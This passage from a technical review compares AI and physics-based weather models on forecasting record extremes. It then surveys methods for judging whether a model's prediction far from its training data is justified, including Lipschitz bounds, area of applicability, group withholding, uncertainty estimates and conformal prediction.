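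Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma, so they repeated their comparison on cases in which the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the record. HRES was again more accurate. But other ways of scoring can reverse the ranking. Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared HRES with three AI models on records in 2022. HRES tended to do best on scores that counted only observed records, while the AI models generally did better on scores that included false alarms. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, while HRES's were mostly false alarms.

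These alternative scores are not neutral either. One of them penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, which favours forecasts that are cautious about predicting an event. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a town might prefer the opposite weighting.

A forecast that is too mild can still be informative. If GraphCast usually predicts 39 °C before a day of 41 °C, a user can correct for it. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used the same method to correct every model's forecasts and turn them into probabilities. GraphCast and FuXi were then more informative than HRES in most settings, and the ranking was largely the same for records. The correction used outcomes from the test period, so these results show the forecasts' potential, not what a user could have achieved at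 the time.

### Which data count as the truth?

Thermometers don't cover every grid cell, so researchers usually compare forecasts with an estimate of the weather. Two options are ERA5, which the AI models were trained on, and the analysis that HRES starts its forecasts from. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and judged the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against its own analysis.

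Van Velthoven and colleagues judged all the models against the same data instead. They took two-day forecasts for 2020, selected the records in ERA5 and calculated the errors on those records twice. The table gives root-mean-square errors in degrees for heat and cold and in metres per second for wind.

| Records | Errors measured against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
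| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat | HRES analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Cold | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold | HRES analysis | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind | HRES analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For the same temperature forecasts and events, the AI models score better than HRES when compared with ERA5, but worse when compared with HRES's own analysis. For wind, HRES scores better against both. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a coarser grid than the original study, so their comparison does not repeat it exactly.

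Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted for operational use, judging all of them against the HRES analysis. HRES again performed best, but the comparison may be biased towards it because the analysis was made with the same physics-based model.

### Forecasting probabilities

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts. If 8 of 50 members exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 16 percent. One standard measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If records occur in 16 percent of such cases, always forecasting 16 percent gives an average score of 0.13, while always forecasting zero gives 0.16. Exaggerating the probability also makes the average score worse.

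Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two AI ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. For heat records forecast three days ahead, GenCast's Brier score was 21 percent better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherNext 2's was 24 percent better. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 11 to 21 percent for GenCast and 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2.

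The physics-based ensemble performed poorly in large part because its range of forecasts was too narrow. A standard statistical correction, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the share of records that exceeded every member's forecast to between 9 and 16 percent. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and its Brier score was still worse than those of the AI ensembles.

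These results used the HRES analysis as the truth. Against ERA5, the comparison was mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Many records appear in only one of the two datasets. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and the HRES analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both.

Measurements from 5,778 weather stations provide a more independent check. WeatherNext 2 had a 10 percent better Brier score than the physics-based ensemble against these measurements for records three days ahead, and GenCast had a 7 percent better score. The AI ensembles' advantage on heat is smaller at the stations, but it therefore does not depend entirely on the choice of gridded data.

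Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to the years 1979 to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that made the 2022 forecasts had trained on data through 2021, according to Van Velthoven and colleagues. Some of the events counted as records may therefore have been within the range of the model's training data for their locations.

### Further beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by defining records from all years between 1979 and 2021. They compared forecasts for 2022 from four AI ensembles and the physics-based one, then raised the threshold beyond the old record in steps. The steps are based on the year-to-year standard deviation of the highest temperature for that month. If the record is 40°C and the standard deviation is 1.5°C, a threshold two standard deviations beyond the record is 43°C.

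For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage over the physics-based ensemble grew as the threshold rose. On a score that reflects both the probability and the size of a record, their two-day forecasts were 18 to 34 percent better with the threshold at the old record, and 55 to 62 percent better with it two standard deviations higher.

The second result is weaker than it looks. Only 28 combinations of grid cell and time exceeded that threshold, and several may belong to the same heatwave. The score also includes all cases without such heat, and the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it appeared in ERA5. Part of the AI advantage therefore came from fewer false alarms. Even when the threshold was the old record, about 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record was broken.

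Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it is different from predicting the size of a heatwave that does occur. There is better evidence that WeatherNext 2 can predict the size of cold extremes. In the 203 cases of cold two standard deviations beyond the old record, its average score was 0.38 degrees, compared with 0.74 for the physics-based ensemble (lower is better).

The gains for wind were less consistent. ArchesWeatherGen outperformed the physics-based ensemble at every threshold and lead time up to ten days. WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were about 16 percent better than the ensemble in two-day forecasts with the old record as the threshold, but about 5 percent worse in ten-day forecasts with a threshold two standard deviations beyond that record. A small version of GenCast was worse than the ensemble throughout.

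AI models show a similar weakness in forecasting tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2, which the paper calls FGN, predicted storm locations better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025. But both WeatherNext 2 and GenCast tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble was closer to the HRES analysis. This is weaker evidence about extrapolation than the FourCastNet experiment, because nobody had removed strong cyclones from these models' training data.

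### The November review

In a November 2026 review, Messori and colleagues concluded, contrary to the October comparisons, that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better than AI models, and that AI models underestimate both how often records occur and how large they are. Only a handful of the 73 peer-reviewed papers they selected dealt explicitly with records, and they relied heavily on Zhang and colleagues for their conclusion. They excluded preprints, so their review did not include the October results on ensembles. They also noted that almost all evaluations of records had used deterministic models and called for independent tests of ensembles.

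Much of the disagreement about record heat comes from the type of model. A single forecast of the mean cannot represent a 16 percent chance of a record. AI ensembles can, and they generally do better than the physics-based ensemble. Changing the reference data can reverse the ranking of deterministic temperature forecasts, and it removes part of the AI ensembles' advantage. The scoring method determines whether missed records or false alarms count more.

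The evidence of a real weakness in AI models is stronger for wind. HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on observed wind records, whichever dataset defined the records or measured the errors. This comparison still counts only events that turned out to be extreme. When both HRES and an AI model predicted a wind record, the AI model had the smaller error against ERA5.

None of these explanations accounts for FourCastNet's failure on strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues compared versions with the same design on the same test. The control had as much training data as the version that failed, but its data included strong tropical cyclones.

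The October comparisons did not repeat this experiment. Their models were trained on decades of global weather, which may include close counterparts of many local records, so success on those records does not show that the models could forecast an event without such counterparts. Wessel and colleagues suggest retraining models without extreme events to find out how much the forecasts depend on similar events in the training data.

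## How can one test whether a particular prediction is justified?

Testing a weather model by retraining it without the strongest cyclones takes a lot of computation. Most users can start with checks that take less computation and need only the training examples and the new input.

### Estimating the slope

Suppose the training examples are (0, 0), (1, 0.2), (2, 0.3) and (3, 2.1), and someone wants to predict the output at x = 2.5. The slopes between neighbours are 0.2, 0.1 and 1.8. If the largest of these is the Lipschitz constant L, the example at 2 allows an output of at most 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, and the example at 3 requires at least 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2. The Lipschitz band then shrinks to the single value 1.2. If L is doubled to 3.6, the band runs from 0.3 to 2.1.

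The single value at x = 2.5 does not show that the prediction is certain, because any measurement there other than exactly 1.2 would produce a slope above 1.8 on one side. The band is also widest in the wrong place, where the examples hardly change. At x = 0.5, with L = 1.8, it runs from −0.7 to 0.9.

*Lipschitz Interpolation* describes the estimate of L as the smallest constant consistent with the data, and calls choosing L the main difficulty of the method. The estimate approaches the true constant as examples accumulate, but any finite training set gives only a lower bound, as with the mangoes. The first three examples alone give a largest slope of 0.2, which would confine the output at x = 3 to between 0.1 and 0.5, but the fourth example shows that the output there is 2.1. According to *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026), samples can support a lower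 confidence bound on L, but nobody can estimate an upper bound without sampling every input.

Noise can also make slopes too large. If two measurements of a flat function are 0.01 apart and each is off by 0.1 in opposite directions, the slope between them is 20. To allow for such errors, *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) subtracts twice the largest possible output error from each difference in output and adds twice the largest possible input error to each distance. If the outputs in the earlier example may be off by up to 0.1, the steepest slope falls from 1.8 to 1.6.

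The same paper uses a standard result to argue that enough data bring the estimate close to the true constant. By its formula, 461 independent random pairs give 99 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of all pairs are steeper than the estimate. But the result doesn't limit how steep those steeper pairs can be.

*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that a function's maximum slope is harder to estimate with more input variables, whatever the function. Two random points in a ten-dimensional unit cube are typically about 1.3 apart. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the slope between two such points is at most about 0.8, however sharply the function changes over shorter distances.

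It helps to compute the largest slope from half the examples and then from all of them. If the second value is clearly larger, the estimate has not settled, and L needs a generous margin above it. If the two values are the same, the function may still be steeper in a gap the examples don't cover.

### Distance from the training examples

Even with a good estimate of L, the band is narrow only if there are training examples close enough to the new input. The simplest check is the distance to the nearest training input. Another is whether the new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, which a computer can test quickly by looking for a weighted average of them that equals the new input.

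Barbiero and colleagues compared accuracy inside and outside the hull on 109 classification datasets, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both false alarms and misses. Logistic regression scored 0.82 inside and 0.78 outside, a support vector machine 0.85 and 0.76, and a random forest 0.88 and 0.82. Predictions were somewhat worse outside the hull on average, but these comparisons did not separate the effect of leaving the hull from that of distance. Checking whether an input is inside the hull is useless when there are more input variables than examples, because the training inputs then lie in a flat slice of the space and a new input almost never falls exactly in that slice.

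Predictions need especially careful checking when a computer picks the input. Software that searches for the concrete mixture with the highest predicted strength will often find one whose strength the model overestimates, far from any tested mixture. To keep such searches near the data, Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, require the input and its predicted output together to lie in the convex hull of the training examples. If the examples are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), the hull at x = 1.5 contains only outputs from 0 to 0.5, so a prediction of 5 fails the check even though 1.5 lies between the training inputs 1 and 2. In their experiments, this rule usually gave a smaller error at the chosen input than existing rules did. However, it can also reject correct predictions, as it would here if the true output at 1.5 were 0.9.

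### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists often map a whole continent from field samples taken in a few places. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a way to mark the part of the map where the model's stated error applies. Their method builds on cross-validation, which splits the examples into groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others.

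1. Divide each input variable by its standard deviation and multiply it by its importance in the model.
2. Measure the distance from the new location to the nearest training example, and divide it by the average distance between training examples. The result is the dissimilarity index.
3. Calculate the same index for every training example, using the nearest example outside its own cross-validation group.
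4. Accept the new location if its index is below a threshold taken from the values in step 3.

Cross-validation measures errors only at the distances that separate its groups. The threshold excludes new cases much further from the data than that, because their error rate is untested. Meyer and Pebesma set the threshold at the 95th percentile. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) gives the current default as the largest value that remains after removing outliers.

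To test the method, Meyer and Pebesma simulated a quantity between 0 and 1 from climate data for Europe, so they knew its true value everywhere. They trained a random forest on 50 random locations. Cross-validation gave a root-mean-square error of 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. The index correlated with the size of the error at 0.71, and at 0.62 without the importance weights.

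The distance to the nearest example does not show how many others are nearby. Schumacher and colleagues therefore count the training examples within the threshold distance. They tested this on a similar simulation with 100 locations, placed either at random or in ten clusters. The table gives root-mean-square errors.

| Locations | Cross-validation | True error, whole map | True error inside the area |
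|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.054 | 0.101 | 0.044 |
| Clustered | 0.105 | 0.109 | 0.078 |

With random locations, about 10 percent of the map lay outside the area, and judging from the figures, the error there was about 0.29. Inside the area, error estimates based on the count explained 74 percent of the variation in the true errors for random locations and 71 percent for clustered ones. Estimates based on the nearest distance explained 57 percent and 40 percent.

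In both simulations the climate variables almost completely determined the output, so gaps in the data caused most of the errors. When important causes are missing from the inputs, though, a prediction can be poor no matter how many examples are nearby. A distance check also misses activity cliffs. In the quantum-chemical tests by Hu and colleagues, more than 80 percent of test molecules had a training molecule with a Tanimoto similarity above 0.5, but errors still rose where similar molecules had different property values.

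### Withholding whole groups

One can test a model's predictions across a gap directly by withholding a known example and predicting it from the rest. If the shopper withholds the mango at 0.4, the nearest-neighbour method uses the one at 0.5, and its prediction is off by 2 points. If the shopper instead withholds the mango at 0.9, the nearest remaining example is 0.4 away, and the prediction is off by 6 points.

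When examples come in clusters, random cross-validation rarely creates large gaps between withheld examples and the training data, because each withheld example has close neighbours left in training. Meyer and Pebesma repeated their simulation with 500 locations in 50 clusters. They estimated an error of 0.021 with random cross-validation and 0.039 when they withheld whole clusters. Each estimate was close to the true error (0.024 and 0.043), but only within its own area of applicability. The area was much larger for the estimate from whole clusters. Schumacher and colleagues choose cross-validation groups so that withheld examples are about as far from the training locations as the places on the final map are.

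For each of ten chemical properties, *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) withheld from training the molecules with the rarest values and tested models on them. Even the best model's average error was three times as large on these molecules as on ordinary test molecules. Many models identified the withheld molecules as unusual but did not predict values beyond the training range. For three models, pretraining on large collections of molecules reduced the error on ordinary test molecules by 12 to 35 percent but did not significantly reduce it on the withheld ones. Testing only on randomly chosen molecules would have missed this limit on the benefit of pretraining.

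BOOM selects molecules by their property values, which can make even a perfect forecast of the mean look too cautious, as with weather records. The effect should be smaller here because the values come from a calculation without random noise. Still, the result is about unusual property values and doesn't directly measure how well models predict the properties of unfamiliar kinds of molecule.

### When withheld groups are easier than they look

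Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests that withheld materials from training by chemical element, position in the periodic table or crystal symmetry. The models predicted formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. On one large database, a graph network explained more than 95 percent of the variance in formation energy in 85 percent of the tests that withheld every compound of a single element.

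The network can make predictions for a withheld element because it receives properties of each element, such as its group in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons, and these often place the withheld element between familiar ones. A language model that treated each element's symbol as a separate token did worst on most of these tests. Predictions for a withheld crystal symmetry are often easier still, because a slight distortion can turn a cubic crystal into one with a different symmetry, so near copies remain in the training set.

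Li and colleagues checked this explanation by compressing the models' representations to two dimensions and measuring how densely the training data covered the region around each withheld material. Of the materials with five or more elements, 92 percent lay in well-covered regions, although the training set contained only materials with fewer elements. The share was 76 percent for magnesium compounds but only 13 percent for oxygen compounds. Predictions explained more than 90 percent of the variance for the covered oxygen compounds and almost none for the rest. The division into covered and uncovered materials matched the errors well here, although a two-dimensional map can distort distances.

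More data did not help with the hardest groups. When the training set without hydrogen grew from 10,000 to 1 million materials, the average error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold and the model increasingly overestimated their energies, even as errors on familiar materials fell. Such a model can still be useful for ranking, since on one database the predictions for withheld hydrogen compounds had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values.

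Later work on materials supports the explanation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings*, found that withholding particular combinations of elements was the easiest of their tests based on chemistry or crystal structure, probably because the same elements occurred in other combinations in training. Withholding whole families of materials or groups of the periodic table was hardest. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that materials can differ overall but share local arrangements of atoms, and it uses those local arrangements to group materials for withholding.

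A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. *Clever Materials* (2026) found that chemical descriptions of materials could be used to predict bibliographic facts about the publications behind the data. In some of its five tasks, models using only those facts predicted a material's properties almost as well as conventional models did. A model may therefore learn which publications tend to report good materials. Withholding test data by source or date makes this shortcut easier to detect, but a model can still use it when test data are withheld at random.

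### Uncertainty estimates

Many models can attach an uncertainty to each prediction, but what that number measures depends on the method. In a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, it depends only on where the examples are. If the prior standard deviation is 1 and there is one exact example a distance t away, the standard kernel with length-scale ℓ gives a variance of

1 − exp(−t²/ℓ²)

With ℓ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.2 at a distance of 0.1, 0.8 at 0.5 and 0.99 at 1. The formula does not include the measured outputs, as Schumacher and colleagues point out for kriging, the name for this method in mapping. The outputs affect the standard deviation only if someone uses them to choose the kernel. For the four examples at the start of this section, the standard deviation is the same at x = 0.5 and x = 2.5 because the inputs are symmetric, even though the output rises by 0.2 across the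 first gap and by 1.8 across the second.

A model's uncertainty may grow away from its training data and still be far too small. For example, a Gaussian process that learned x² between −1 and 1 predicts almost 0 at x = 3. If the prior's standard deviation is 1, the prediction's is about 1 too, so the true value, 9, is about nine standard deviations away.

An ensemble is a set of models trained with different random starts or samples of the data, and its uncertainty is measured by how much the models disagree. Disagreement can expose predictions that depend on chance in training, but not errors that all the models share. Every tree in a random forest gives a constant prediction beyond its last cut, so the trees disagree no more at x = 3,000 than at x = 3. In Meyer and Pebesma's simulation, the spread among the trees had a quite different spatial pattern from the true errors. Neural networks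 also shared errors when Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble of ReLU networks on 1/r² and tested it at unfamiliar distances r. The ensemble's average disagreement was only 9 percent of its average error, because all the networks continued in nearly the same straight line.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) describes a network whose uncertainty grows as an input's hidden representation moves away from those of the training examples. To achieve this, the method limits how much the hidden layers can distort distances and replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. In tests on photographs and on requests to a conversational system, a single network of this kind gave uncertainty estimates about as good as those of an ensemble. But its uncertainty can't reveal an activity cliff, where two similar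 molecules differ sharply in activity, if the network places the two molecules close together.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts an interval around any model's output without assuming that the target is smooth. The user sets aside some calibration examples and records the size of the model's error on each. With 99 examples, the 90th smallest error gives the half-width of the interval. The interval contains the true output at least 90 percent of the time, provided that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable. This means that every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is when they are drawn at random from one population.

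The conformal coverage guarantee is an average over many repetitions, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) stresses, and does not hold for each input separately. Suppose 92 percent of cases are easy, with errors below 1, and the rest are hard, with errors above 5. A fixed-width interval with 90 percent average coverage then has a half-width below 1, so it covers about 98 percent of the easy cases and none of the hard ones.

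If half of the later cases are hard, coverage falls to 49 percent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a similar pair of groups to explain this failure under distribution shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) reports an experiment on airfoil data in which coverage averaged 90.2 percent on ordinary test cases and 82.2 percent after the researchers made some kinds of input more common.

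The remedy is to weight each calibration error by how much more or less common its kind of input has become. In the example, hard cases go from 8 to 50 percent of inputs, so each gets a weight of 50/8, and each easy case gets 50/92. Hard cases then carry half the total weight, the 90th percentile falls among their errors, and the half-width rises above 5. This restores the average guarantee, but only if the user knows the weights and if the relation between inputs and outputs has stayed the same. *JAWS* (2022) explains that when the shift is unknown, fixed weights generally leave a gap between the promised coverage and the guaranteed coverage.

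If the calibration set lacks some kind of input, such as hard cases, reweighting can't show how large the model's errors on those inputs are. The standard correction also assumes that the new inputs do not depend on the training data. That assumption fails when researchers use a model trained on those data to choose which molecule to test next, so that case needs a different correction.

### Distant inputs whose answers the data determine

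All the distance checks treat a faraway input as less certain. In September 2026, Rocha and colleagues described a case where this ranking was backwards. Their target function was sin(x² + y²). The 1,200 training points lay in a quarter of a ring, between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, and the test points lay between 2.2 and 4 from it.

The sine repeats whenever x² + y² grows by 2π. A test point at distance 3 from the origin has x² + y² = 9, and 9 − 2π is about 2.72, so the point has the same output as training points at distance 1.65. A test point at distance 2.4 is closer to the training set but has no matching training point. Someone who knows that the target repeats can get the outputs for 56.3 percent of the test points from the training data.

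The points with known answers were further from the training set on average than the others (1.16 against 0.82), and an ensemble of six networks disagreed more about them. In a random pair with one point of each kind, the one with a known answer is further from the training set 69 percent of the time and has more ensemble disagreement 67 percent of the time. Someone who relied on either signal would tend to wrongly discard the points with known answers.

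However, the signals were right about the networks. The ensemble's average error was 4.43 on the points that the repetition determines and 4.21 on the rest, so warning against its predictions was appropriate for both. Distance was misleading only as a guide to what a person who had found the rule could know.

Rocha and colleagues found the rule by searching through formulas, and its error on those distant points was about 10^−16. The data contained no noise, and the search could use the sine as a building block. When they removed the sine, the search returned a wrong formula without any warning. That formula's error on the training data was far too large for exact measurements, which would have alerted a careful user, but noise in real data can hide such a misfit. The experiment covers only one artificial target, so it doesn't show how often distance is a misleading guide in practice.

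### What the checks cannot exclude

Suppose the target in the first example has a narrow spike between x = 2.4 and x = 2.6 that reaches 5. The spike changes none of the four data points, so the slopes, distances, errors on withheld points, uncertainty estimates and prediction at 2.5 are the same with or without it.

Further random tests can only show that such exceptions are rare. If an exception affects a share p of inputs, n random tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a user can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of similar inputs fail. The user still can't know whether the next input is one of them. A limit of L = 3.6 would rule out the spike, but the data can't establish that limit.

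A user who needs more assurance can measure the output at or near the new input. A measurement at x = 2.5 would show whether the prediction is correct, and would probably also show whether L = 1.8 was too small. Meyer and Pebesma suggest using the dissimilarity index to decide where to take new field samples.

Known structure can replace a measurement. If the output can never fall as x rises, the value at 2.5 must lie between 0.3 and 2.1. This rules out the spike and gives the same range as L = 3.6 without having to guess L.

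Without new data or known structure, the user can report the range from 0.3 to 2.1 instead of the value 1.2. The range is enough if the decision would be the same anywhere in it. If the decision depends on whether the output exceeds 1, the user has to abstain. Rocha and colleagues point out that abstaining also rejects some predictions that would have been right.
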